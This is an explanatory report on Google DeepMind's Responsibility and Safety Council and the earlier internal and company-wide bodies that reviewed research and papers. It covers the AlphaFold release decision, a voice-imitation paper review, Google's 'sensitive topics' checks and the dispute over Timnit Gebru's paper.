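# Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and its role in research publication

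## What the council is and what kinds of review a research paper can face

The Responsibility and Safety Council is an internal review group at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models and does much of its AI research. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, the council "evaluates Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against our AI Principles", the rules for AI work that Google issued in 2018 and revised in February 2025. The company says the council works by "advising and partnering with research and product teams on our highest impact work". Two executives, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, chair it.

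Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an in-house laboratory it had run since 2011, to form Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which belongs to the holding company Alphabet.

People outside the company care who decides what Google DeepMind publishes because much of the field builds on its papers. In 2017, researchers at Google Brain introduced the Transformer, a neural-network design that, according to Google DeepMind's own history, underlies almost all large language models. These include models made by Google's competitors. Biologists depend on DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Belias (2024) reported in *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* that AlphaFold's public database had more than 1.8 million users.

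Papers are also one of the main ways outsiders learn about the faults of commercial models. A company that sells models and also studies their weaknesses has an interest in which findings are published, so it matters to readers who reviews them and what the reviewers may refuse. But publishing a paper can also give a dangerous method to anyone who reads it, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

### The bodies involved

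Several groups with similar names share the work of review at Google and Google DeepMind, or did so in the past.

- The Institutional Review Committee was DeepMind's review committee before the merger, and met every two weeks to assess projects, papers and collaborations.
- Google's company-wide review applied the AI Principles to research and AI projects across the whole company.
- The AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg leads, advises on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that could match people at most intellectual work.
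- The Launch Review forum is the Google DeepMind body that approves model releases.
- The AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, who make recommendations on the long-term effects of AGI.
- The Trust & Compliance Council is a Google body that can approve safety plans for models.
- The responsibility team is the staff of about 90 under Helen King who moved from Google DeepMind to Google's Global Affairs organisation in September 2026.

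### Four separate decisions

A research project can be reviewed at four points, and approval at one does not settle the others. Suppose a team wants to train a model to design new enzymes. The first decision is whether the team may start, which includes whether it gets the computing power, may use the data it wants, and may work with an outside laboratory. Once there are results, the second decision is whether the team may publish a paper and how much detail to include. The third is whether and how to release the model. The company could offer it as an online service, or let people download its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run it themselves. Finally, Google might build the model into a product for drug companies, and would then have to decide whether to launch it.

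Google could make different decisions about publishing the enzyme paper and releasing the model. It could publish the paper without releasing the model, or sell access to the model without explaining how the team trained it.

Some of these decisions are also much easier to reverse than others. Google can cancel a project, withdraw a product or repair a model that runs on its own servers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which sets rules for severe risks from its most capable models, provides for monitoring after release and for new safeguards if incidents call for them. Google cannot take back what a published paper has disclosed. In this respect, publishing a paper is closer to releasing a model's weights, which Google notes in the same framework may let other people remove the model's safeguards. That gives a cautious reviewer a reason to be strict with papers. But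 a paper is usually less useful to a wrongdoer than a working model, because the wrongdoer still needs the skill and the computers to rebuild what the paper describes.

Google's public statements are clearer about model releases than about projects. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Applications that use those models go through separate risk reviews and launch forums. The best evidence about projects is a June 2026 job notice, Google DeepMind's *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team, DeepMind*, which lists duties that include leading ethics and safety reviews of projects and frequently presenting project assessments to the council.

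Neither document contains a comparable sentence about papers. The council's remit covers "research", which could easily include papers, and the Institutional Review Committee did assess them. But it is only an inference that authors at Google DeepMind must get the council's agreement before submitting a paper.

### Grounds for holding back a paper

Reviewers can object to a paper for different reasons, and the outcome can range from a deleted paragraph to a permanent refusal to publish.

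Some objections concern hazard, meaning the harm other people could do with the paper. Suppose a team discovers a short string of text that makes most commercial chatbots ignore their safety training. A reviewer might ask the team to leave the string out, or to delay publication until the affected companies have fixed the fault.

Commercial grounds concern the company's own interests. If a team learns how to train a model at half the usual cost, managers may delay the paper for a year to keep competitors from copying the method. They might also dislike a paper that ranks Gemini below a competitor's model on medical questions, because it would embarrass Google.

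Lawyers may check whether a paper breaks an agreement. For example, a hospital might share patients' scans with a research team on condition that none are published, so the authors would have to remove any figure that shows one, even if it looks harmless. Colleagues may also decide that a paper isn't good enough yet. If the authors ran their main experiment only once, a colleague might ask for five more runs before they submit.

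Safety concerns can overlap with concerns about reputation or commercial advantage. If the chatbot with the weak safety training is Gemini, publication could both endanger users and embarrass Google, and a reviewer could cite the danger while caring more about the embarrassment. One rough test is whether the reviewer would object as strongly if the fault were in a competitor's model. The remedy is another clue. A reviewer worried about danger would usually ask to leave out a detail or wait for a repair, whereas a fixed waiting period for every paper on a topic looks more like an attempt to protect a commercial lead. Neither test is conclusive, and a company may also want a standard delay to give its safety staff time to read the papers.

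The council's stated standard is the AI Principles, which are most relevant to objections that a paper could cause harm. Google DeepMind does not describe the council as protecting trade secrets, reviewing contracts or checking statistics, which research managers, lawyers and fellow scientists presumably do. So a report that Google DeepMind held back a paper is not, by itself, evidence that the council did it.

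### Four degrees of authority

A group that reviews a research paper may have the final say over it or no power over it, and the difference becomes clear when the group objects.

| Degree | What the body does | What happens when it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Gives an opinion to the people who decide | They may go ahead anyway |
| Endorsing | Formally supports a plan or document that others wrote | The work lacks that support, but no rule stops it |
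| Approving | Gives a permission that the work needs | The work stops, unless someone more senior overrules the body |
| Veto that others cannot override | Has the last word | The work stops, whatever the chief executive wants |

Most of the company's language about the council and its predecessor fits the top row of the table. *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly* (Ibrahim, 2022) describes a leadership group at DeepMind that "advises on the potential risks and social impact of our research". The council's current description also includes the word "advising".

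The word "approved" occurs once in connection with the council, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Under this framework, staff test a model for signs that it is nearing a capability that could cause severe harm, such as substantial help with a biological attack. If the results cross an alert threshold, staff assess the risk and draw up a response plan, which may put release or further development on hold. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review and approve the plan. Google DeepMind gave three examples of these bodies, joined by "and/or": the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust & Compliance Council. On a plain reading, approval by any one of them could be enough, so the Responsibility and Safety Council might approve a plan, but its approval is not necessarily required. The passage is also about models, and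 a power to approve their response plans does not extend to papers.

Outsiders have trouble telling from results whether a review is advisory or binding. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026) explains that he resigned over Google's agreement to supply AI to the US military. He also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, which he takes as a sign that the company has an ethics review that can stop at least some projects. He may be right, but managers could also have dropped the contract on advice they were free to ignore. Only a case in which the reviewers objected and someone senior wanted to go ahead would show whether the review was binding. Turner's example also concerns a contract rather than a research paper, and he does not connect it with the council.

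People at DeepMind have sought the strongest degree, a veto that nobody can override. According to Turner, Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's co-founders, tried to place the laboratory under a partly independent board, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused. Hassabis later told his biographer, in remarks that Turner quotes in an essay for Transformer, that he had first wanted safety guarantees that required no trust, but had then chosen to build trust and have a seat "at the table" when safety questions came up. He argues that a formal board would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis. Turner replies that an executive at the table faces the same crisis with less openness, and with shares and friendships that discourage doing the right thing.

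Hassabis doubts that a board would use its powers well, while Turner doubts that anyone without formal powers can resist pressure. Both points have some force. Whichever of them is right, the council is unlikely to hold a veto over the company because company executives chair it, and no public document describes it as having one.

A body can also have influence beyond its formal rank. Turner drew up a plan for a seven-seat board that would review Google's contracts but could only advise Pichai and the company's chief scientist in private. If they overruled the board, this would be disclosed in a yearly report to all AI employees, and the company would have to give notice before dissolving it. Google did not adopt the plan, but it shows how an adviser can gain influence if ignoring the advice has consequences. The council could in principle have influence of this kind that no formal description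 would reveal.

### What the public record contains

Evidence about the council comes from a handful of sources. The company's own web pages and presentations are the easiest to quote but give the least detail. They also repeat one another. In September 2024, Belias, then head of product policy and partnerships at Google DeepMind, showed slides that describe the council in nearly the same words as the *Responsibility & Safety* page, so the two amount to one statement by the company.

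Technical reports and safety frameworks are more exact because they set out procedures, but they cover models. Later versions can also be vaguer. Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework named three councils, but the April 2026 version leaves the decision on releasing a high-risk model to "the appropriate governance function", and its section on governance names no council. This may reflect a change in who decides or only in the wording.

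Google DeepMind's job notices for an *AI Ethics & Safety Manager*, with a deadline in July 2024, and an *Operational Ethics & Safety Manager*, removed from a recruitment site in November 2025, describe much the same routine as the notice of June 2026. Staff work with a project team, lead the ethics and safety review, and present their assessment to the council or other senior people "on a frequent basis". This is fairly solid evidence of how projects reach the council, because an employer has little reason to invent duties that a new employee would expect to perform in the first month. None of the three notices lists papers among the things that these staff review.

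Journalists and former employees provide details that the company leaves out. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some staff feared the responsibility team would lose independence after the move. The Next Web (2023) reported that an internal review committee included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, engineers and policy specialists. Former employees such as Turner have seen the company from inside, but they tend to write after a dispute and about the subject of that dispute, which in Turner's case was military contracts.

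Google DeepMind appears not to have published a charter for the council or a full list of its members. Its descriptions of the council include no minutes and no count of the papers the council has read, changed or stopped. By contrast, Google named the members of a panel of outsiders in 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, but soon ended the panel.

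The phrase "highest impact work" suggests that the council reviews only some of the laboratory's work. The company has not explained who selects that work, whether a paper can be selected separately from the project that produced it, or who prevails when the council and a head of research disagree, all of which a charter would settle.

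## DeepMind's own review committee before the merger, to April 2023

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders wanted to settle who would control AGI if they ever built it. 9to5Google, drawing on a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reported that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. According to one unnamed person familiar with the deal, the contract prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The companies kept the board's membership secret, but all three founders were rumoured to be members.

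The board had little to do with everyday research. In October 2017 co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told Wired UK that it dealt with the ethics of AGI, which Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* described as a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook. The board would therefore have had no obvious reason to read papers on subjects such as speech recognition.

DeepMind's work with hospitals had much more open oversight. Outsiders could follow it in a way they could not follow the AGI board's work. When the company launched DeepMind Health in February 2016, it set up a panel of outside reviewers, which listed nine members in its annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). Its chair, Julian Huppert, called the panel a "very unusual and brave arrangement" for a commercial company and knew of only one other like it. The panel published its criticisms and DeepMind answered them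 in public. For example, in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, Dominic King (2018) acknowledged the panel's earlier questions about how the company governed data.

### The failed talks on autonomy

The founders kept asking for more independence for years after the sale. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, and the Wall Street Journal first reported this the following month. According to a summary in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), DeepMind's leaders had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. They believed no single corporation should control such a powerful technology.

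Neither proposal made financial sense for Google, which had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and had covered its losses since. TIME's *Google's AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers 'Gift to Humanity' with Protein Structure Solution* (2022) reported that Alphabet wrote off $1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. DeepMind made its first profit, $60 million, in 2020, but all of it came from selling AI to other parts of Alphabet. DeepMind was therefore bargaining with a company it depended on for both funding and sales.

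Hassabis told employees on a video call that the talks had failed and that an ethics board would review DeepMind's work. Senior Google executives would hold most of the seats. Singh's account, Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) and The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (May 2021) agree on this point, but all three retell the Journal's story, so they amount to a single press report. The Verge added that the Journal's reporter had identified the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, and Fudzilla added that Suleyman was a member.

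A contract had reportedly already given an ethics board control of AGI, but the founders may have kept negotiating because it covered only a future invention and left Google in charge of the laboratory's budget, staff and present research. The unnamed source may also have overstated the contract's force. Either way, by 2021 DeepMind had failed to get independent control of its work as a whole, and the board that Hassabis described to staff consisted mostly of people from the parent company.

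That board was separate from the Institutional Review Committee, which was made up of DeepMind's own specialists and reviewed work regularly. How the two divided their duties is unclear. DeepMind's account of the AlphaFold decision, the most detailed description of the committee's work, does not mention the board.

### When the committee began

DeepMind did not publish a founding date for the committee. It must have existed by 2021, because it endorsed the plan for releasing AlphaFold, and the first release under that plan came out that year.

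The committee may have begun earlier, in 2018. A second-hand summary of a profile of Helen King gives that year for the present council, which would have to mean the committee it grew out of. The date is plausible because Ibrahim became DeepMind's first chief operating officer in 2018, and according to TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), her job had a strong focus on building AI responsibly. But her arrival does not prove that the committee started then, so the date remains unconfirmed.

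DeepMind also had a motive for regular internal review by then. In 2015 it began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, on an app to alert doctors to acute kidney injury. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law when it sent patient data to DeepMind. When asked at a conference in June 2022 what the company had learned from the affair, Colin Murdoch, DeepMind's chief business officer, said it was important to review work when projects start and to get "the right eyes" on it (Wodecki, 2022, *AI Summit 2022*). He did not say that the affair had led DeepMind to create the committee.

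### How the committee worked

*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, a September 2022 company post by Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, gives the fullest description of the committee. It lists papers separately from projects in the committee's remit, so the committee could presumably review a paper even if the project behind it had caused no concern at the start.

The committee probably did not read every paper. Its fortnightly schedule allowed about 26 meetings a year, while DeepMind was publishing hundreds of papers, starting projects and signing up partners. Someone must have decided which papers the committee would see. That person's judgement may have mattered as much as the committee's, since a paper that nobody referred would have escaped this review. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not explain how the selection worked.

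The committee had a rotating membership of experts, including researchers, ethicists, and safety and security specialists. Rotation let the company bring in a biologist or a security specialist when a project called for one, and no single team could dominate the reviews for long. But new members may not have known how the committee had decided similar cases. The members DeepMind listed by profession also appear to have been employees, who might later have to work with colleagues whose papers they had criticised.

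According to the post, members regularly found ways to increase a technology's benefits, suggested which research and applications "to change or slow", and pointed out projects that needed outside advice. These powers are advisory, and the post does not describe the committee rejecting a paper or any penalty for authors who ignored its suggestions.

University ethics committees usually have more power than DeepMind's committee had, but over a narrower range of questions. *Looking before we leap* (2022), an Ada Lovelace Institute study based on workshops and interviews with committee members and researchers, found that such committees can refuse to let a study begin unless the researchers change its design. They mainly protect research participants, for instance by checking for informed consent. They usually review a study once, before it starts, and do not consider how others might later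 use the results. DeepMind's committee did consider such uses, and it reviewed finished work as well as plans.

### The Operating Principles

The committee worked alongside DeepMind's Operating Principles, a set of ten short rules. The first six are commitments to social benefit, scientific excellence and integrity, safety and ethics, accountability to people, sharing knowledge responsibly, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The remaining four describe what DeepMind would not pursue:

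- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that the principles had guided DeepMind's decisions since its founding in 2010 and that the company kept refining them. The wording they published in 2022 is probably much more recent, because its four exclusions closely follow the list in Google's AI Principles of 2018, and they call the two sets of rules consistent. The ban on weapons later caused conflict inside the company. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes Google's 2026 agreement with the US military as a U-turn on DeepMind's promise.

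The exclusions are mostly useful for deciding whether to start a project. A reviewer could cite the rule on weapons to stop a missile-guidance project before it produced a paper to review. The exclusions are less helpful for a project that DeepMind has good reason to pursue but whose results someone else could misuse. For example, research on how viruses enter human cells might lead to a vaccine but also help someone make a virus more infectious.

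The fifth principle, on sharing knowledge responsibly, applies directly to such a paper. It commits DeepMind to sharing what it learns, though the word "responsibly" allows it to withhold some results. The principle does not specify how likely or how serious a harm must be to justify withholding a result, or who has to make the case. If DeepMind publishes by default, a worried reviewer must give a reason to stop. The authors must instead show that a paper is safe if DeepMind requires this before publication, and many more papers would be delayed. Two reviewers could sincerely apply the principle and disagree about the same paper. However, the principle offers little support for delaying a paper on commercial grounds.

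### The AlphaFold decision

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

Every two years, researchers test programs of this kind in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. Entrants predict protein structures that other scientists have only recently worked out by experiment, and the organisers compare the predictions with the experimental results. While preparing for the 2020 contest, DeepMind realised that AlphaFold might do very well. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, staff then asked how AlphaFold could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have, and how DeepMind could share it responsibly.

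DeepMind lacked expertise in many of the subjects involved, so it consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. The company says it was initially cautious about the possible harm. The experts persuaded it that AlphaFold "would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins", because many practical barriers remained.

The experts were judging how much AlphaFold would add to a wrongdoer's existing abilities. Someone who knows the shape of a toxin still has to make it, keep it stable and get it into a victim, and a prediction helps little with those steps. The experts added that DeepMind would need to evaluate later advances carefully.

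Other biological software carries more risk than AlphaFold. TIME described a study in which researchers at a drug discovery company found that, with small changes, their program could generate toxic molecules like the nerve agent VX, including some unknown to science. Their program proposed new molecules, whereas AlphaFold predicted the shape of a protein whose sequence the user already had. Ewan Birney, director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, told reporters that opening up AlphaFold was far less risky than giving anyone access to a drug discovery program. He added that scientists could also use AlphaFold's predictions to design antidotes and vaccines. Birney's institute was DeepMind's partner in the release, so he had a stake in it, but his distinction is reasonable.

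The consultation also changed what DeepMind released. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted structure, and DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, which could lead a biologist to waste months on a wrong structure. The outside experts argued for keeping these predictions and labelling them clearly, and DeepMind agreed. Low scores turned out to be informative because, as TNW explained, they are a good indicator that a protein is inherently disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape.

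This is the best-documented case of advice altering a DeepMind release. The advice came from outside experts rather than the committee, and it led DeepMind to publish more than it had planned. The original worry was about the quality of the predictions, so this is not an example of reviewers removing dangerous material.

The experts were also concerned about fairness, because research on diseases that mainly affect poorer countries receives little funding, and the scientists who do it might gain less from AlphaFold than well-funded laboratories would. The experts encouraged DeepMind to offer these scientists practical help.

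On the basis of this advice, the committee "endorsed a set of AlphaFold releases". The set had several parts:

- DeepMind published two papers in Nature with open-source code. Soon afterwards it added an online notebook in which anyone could enter a protein sequence and get a prediction.
- With the European Bioinformatics Institute, it opened a free database that at first included every protein in the human body. By September 2022 the database held more than 200 million structures, for nearly every protein known to science.
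- The database showed structures in 3D and marked which parts of a prediction had high or low confidence.
- DeepMind formed partnerships with groups in underfunded fields, including the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which works on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

The committee thus considered the papers as part of a larger plan. This makes sense when assessing hazards, because a biologist with no programming experience could use the database immediately, without rebuilding the method from a paper.

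It is less clear how much of the list the committee saw before giving its endorsement. The online notebook came after the papers, and the expansion to 200 million structures came in July 2022. DeepMind again cited its consultation with more than 30 experts when it announced the expansion. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not explain whether the committee reviewed this much larger collection separately.

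### The limits of the AlphaFold case

DeepMind chose this example itself, and it describes AlphaFold as one of its "most complex and rewarding projects". Few of its other papers probably had 30 outside advisers. Five people wrote the post, including Ibrahim and two of the laboratory's research leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Pushmeet Kohli. All five had reason to present the process favourably, and they do not name the outside experts or report how many disagreed with the conclusion.

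The decision was also easier than many a review committee might face. The experts thought the added danger was small, and many of them argued strongly for free access. Openness also suited the company because AlphaFold was, as TIME noted, good publicity. Nothing in the account suggests that a senior manager wanted a different outcome, so the case did not test whether the committee's decisions were binding.

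In July 2022 Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind had made adjustments after its risk assessment to be "careful" with the structures of viral proteins, which suggested that it had withheld them as a hazard. A spokesperson soon corrected this, saying that DeepMind had excluded viral proteins for technical reasons. The correction may well be accurate, since a chief executive can misremember a detail of a large project. But the company had given two different reasons for the same omission, and it did not publish a written record of the committee's decision, which could have settled the matter.

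Such secrecy was common. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many corporate review committees kept their processes and decisions private to protect trade secrets, and used strict non-disclosure agreements with outside experts. DeepMind was more open about AlphaFold, describing its process and inviting comment. It also came close to following a recommendation from the institute to assess high-risk research at several stages, including a separate review at publication. DeepMind had begun asking about harm before the contest, and the committee then considered what form the release should take.

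A refusal would be much harder for outsiders to detect. If the committee had persuaded a team to abandon a paper because it was dangerous, DeepMind could hardly have described the paper in detail without revealing the dangerous information. The lack of any publicly known refusal before the merger is therefore weak evidence that none took place. DeepMind could still have published a yearly count of the papers the committee reviewed, changed or delayed without disclosing anything hazardous.

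Hassabis expected that DeepMind would sometimes have to be less open. He told TIME in 2022 that if future systems carried risks, researchers would need to consider other ways of giving people access, "not necessarily open sourcing everything". When Google DeepMind published its paper on AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it initially withheld the code, though commercial interests could also explain that choice.

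Hassabis told employees about the merger with Google Brain on 20 April 2023, in a message that Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day. The committee seems to have outlasted the announcement, since TNW's interview with Ibrahim in June still described an internal review committee and the Operating Principles as part of how the company worked. Google DeepMind now calls the Responsibility and Safety Council its "longstanding internal review group", which suggests that the council is the old committee under a new name.

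## Google's company-wide review of research and AI projects, 2018 to 2024

Until the merger, Google Brain researchers worked under a different system from DeepMind's, in which their papers could go through two kinds of internal review. Reviewers in the research division checked papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Ethics specialists from elsewhere in Google separately considered whether some projects fitted the AI Principles.

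### The AI Principles of 2018

Google published the AI Principles in June 2018, after employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's algorithms to analyse drone surveillance footage. The company set seven objectives for its AI, which should:

- be socially beneficial
- avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias
- be built and tested for safety
- be accountable to people
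- incorporate privacy design principles
- uphold high standards of scientific excellence
- be made available for uses that accord with these principles.

Google also ruled out much the same four kinds of application as DeepMind's Operating Principles, including weapons and technologies likely to cause overall harm. The rule on overall harm still allowed Google to go ahead with a risky technology if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" and added suitable safety constraints.

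Google would judge possible misuse by considering how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful purpose, whether it was already widely available, how large its impact might be, and whether Google was providing a general tool or a custom one. A reviewer could also ask most of these questions about a paper. For example, if a dozen laboratories had already described a way to clone voices, one more paper on the method would add little danger.

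Google called the Principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", so they covered research from the start. Under the objective on scientific excellence, Google promised to "responsibly share AI knowledge", partly by publishing research. Like DeepMind's principle on sharing, this left reviewers to decide what "responsibly" meant.

### The Responsible Innovation team

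Jen Gennai, who co-wrote the Principles, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to apply them, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The team began with about six full-time employees. It included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, policy and privacy advisers and lawyers, some of them part-time. 9to5Google noted in 2018 that Google did not name the team's members.

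Any group at Google could ask the team for advice. According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, reviewers also considered "an ongoing pipeline of new AI research papers, product ideas and other projects". They could therefore review a paper even if its authors had not asked them to. Reviewers weighed the likely benefits and harms, consulted specialists inside the company, and followed precedents from earlier cases.

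Reviewers could approve a project, approve it with recommendations, ask for more extensive changes, or refuse it. Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024) reported that the team sometimes blocked projects, and that it stopped the release of image generators and voice synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. But most teams did not have to seek its guidance, whereas every project had to undergo a privacy review.

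Google cannot have examined every paper closely in its company-wide review. It carried out more than 100 AI Principles reviews in the first six months, including reviews of products and business deals. Between 2018 and the end of 2021, it published more than 3,300 research papers, according to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). The number of reviews rose to more than 500 in 2023, but most concerned putting generative AI models into products, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Google reviewed all generative AI projects that year, which may have been an exception to the voluntary system that Wired described.

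Google has described a few reviews of research, and their effects were mostly mild. In December 2018, Google reported that a team working on visual speech recognition, which identifies words from a speaker's lip movements, had changed its work that year to explain the benefits for disabled people and the limits of the model. Later, researchers at Google Translate asked for a review of a set of Wikipedia biographies they had assembled to test translation software for gender bias. The reviewers recommended publishing a data card, a structured description of how the researchers made and tested the dataset. According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, this kind of documentation was the "consistent outcome" for datasets and models.

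### Product committees and the Advanced Technology Review Council

Some parts of Google set up their own review committees. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, had one for new AI products and another for early-stage deals to build custom AI for customers. The deals committee consisted of four senior executives, and its decisions had to be unanimous. In 2019 the products committee decided against a tool for judging people's creditworthiness because the tool might treat women and minority groups unfairly. The deals committee later turned down many requests for similar tools.

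Google created a Health Ethics Committee in 2020, with members from bioethics, clinical medicine, law, privacy, research and business. The committee covered health research as well as products, so it could have reviewed medical AI studies. Google describes it as a forum for "guidance and decision-making" but does not explain when its decisions were binding.

The most difficult cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. Hassabis told DeepMind staff in 2021 that a board would review their work, and this council was reportedly that board. It was separate from the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a panel of outsiders that Google announced and ended in spring 2019.

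The Advanced Technology Review Council took cases that other reviewers had escalated or that might set a precedent, and made policy that covered several products. In 2018 it backed Google Cloud's proposal not to offer general-purpose facial recognition. Cloud later developed a narrow tool for recognising celebrities and sought the council's approval before releasing it. These decisions about permission go further than the advice that most public accounts of DeepMind's committee describe.

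The council also made at least one decision about a whole field of research. In 2021 it considered large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can write and answer questions. It decided that research on them "could continue cautiously", but that Google should launch no such model without a full AI Principles review. In 2022 it twice reviewed LaMDA, a conversational language model, and chose further testing and safeguards over a faster launch. Google still published a research paper about LaMDA that year.

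The executives on the council were senior enough to enforce a refusal, but they also ran the businesses that would lose money if they refused. Google's examples suggest they were sometimes willing to accept such a loss. However, the company chose which examples to publish, and it has not described a case in which the council stopped a research paper.

### A paper on imitating voices

Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes in unusual detail an ethics review of a paper on a system that could learn to imitate a new speaker from a small amount of recorded speech. The system might give a voice back to people who had lost theirs through illness, but a fraudster could also use it to impersonate someone or get past a voice-recognition security system.

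The reviewers considered whether publishing the paper might cause overall harm, and whether the system would copy the voices of some groups more easily than others. They concluded that the potential for misuse was limited because the system needed better recordings than a typical clip from the internet, and listeners could still tell the imitation from the real person. They cleared the paper, but Google did not plan to release the models, or the code for making them from arbitrary recordings, because of the "risk of overall harm".

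Google described the authors only as a research group within the company. *Sample Efficient Adaptive Text-to-Speech* (Chen, Assael and colleagues, 2018) has almost the same title as the case and lists its affiliation as "DeepMind & Google". The title and content strongly suggest that this is the paper Google reviewed. If so, at least one paper with DeepMind authors went through Google's ethics review years before the merger. One case does not show that this was routine, and Google did not say whether DeepMind's own committee had also considered the paper.

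The risk looks somewhat greater in the paper than in Google's summary. Chen and colleagues needed no more than ten minutes of good audio to imitate a new speaker. In one test, people rated the most successful imitations 4.13 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.38 for real speech. The researchers also found that their samples could confuse a leading speaker verification system, which checks identity by voice. Google's summary mentions voice-activated security as a concern, but its reasons for clearing the paper are about recording quality and human listeners. The reviewers may have discussed the software result in private.

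### Publication approval and "sensitive topics"

Authors at Google also needed approval to publish, which was separate from ethics review. Fortune (2020) reported an email in which Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the company required two weeks for internal review. Staff from several parts of the company could join the review.

In June 2020 Google added another round of checks for "sensitive topics". Dave and Dastin revealed this in a Reuters report in December, based on internal communications and interviews with researchers. Dozens of subjects could trigger the review. They included:

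- analysis of faces or of people's feelings
- sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation
- bias in Google's own services
- systems that recommend or personalise web content
- China, Iran and Israel
- COVID-19, religion and location data
- the oil, insurance and telecoms industries, home security and self-driving vehicles.

Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they started work on such a topic. It explained on an internal page that seemingly harmless projects were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

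Dave and Dastin described three papers that authors had changed after company reviews, some of them at a late stage:

- **Recommendation systems.** A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". They removed all references to Google products, including YouTube. A draft had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and lead to political polarisation. The published version instead says that they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.
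- **Translation.** After a request from reviewers, the authors softened a reference to mistakes made by Google Translate.
- **Memorised data.** Researchers had shown that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. A draft explained how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. The authors removed the passages on legal risk, and Google published the paper.

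None of these changes made anyone safer. Removing YouTube's name from a paper protects the company from embarrassment but does not reduce the risks to YouTube's users. The changes to the third paper are easier to defend, since a company's lawyers will naturally worry when its own employees write that its technology may be illegal. But readers still lost information about a risk that the researchers considered real.

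Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist at Google, told Reuters that if the company blocked suitable research for reasons unrelated to good peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship". But the manager who asked for a positive tone also said that the authors should not hide from the real challenges, and Dean pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The company was therefore probably not suppressing the whole subject, though readers cannot tell from the number of papers what their authors had taken out.

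### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru led Google's 12-person AI ethics team with Mitchell. In 2020 she and four other Google scientists wrote a paper about the ethics of large language models, which Google used in products such as its search engine. They argued that these models could disadvantage marginalised groups. Fortune reported that Google asked Gebru either to withdraw the paper or to remove the Google authors' affiliation with the company.

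Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had made arrangements for her team. She also sent a message to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, accusing Google of claiming to support diversity without acting on it.

Gebru's employment then ended abruptly. Google said it had accepted her resignation and brought it forward. Gebru said she had been fired, and Fortune reported her account that managers had called her message "inconsistent with the duties of a manager". Both agreed that she had raised the possibility of leaving, but she had proposed to leave later and only if Google refused her conditions, so Google chose the timing.

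Google said it objected to the paper's quality. In his email to staff, Dean wrote that a "cross-functional team" had found it "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said it overlooked too much relevant research, and later added that it dwelt on possible harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. Platformer published both his email and Gebru's message to the mailing list in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

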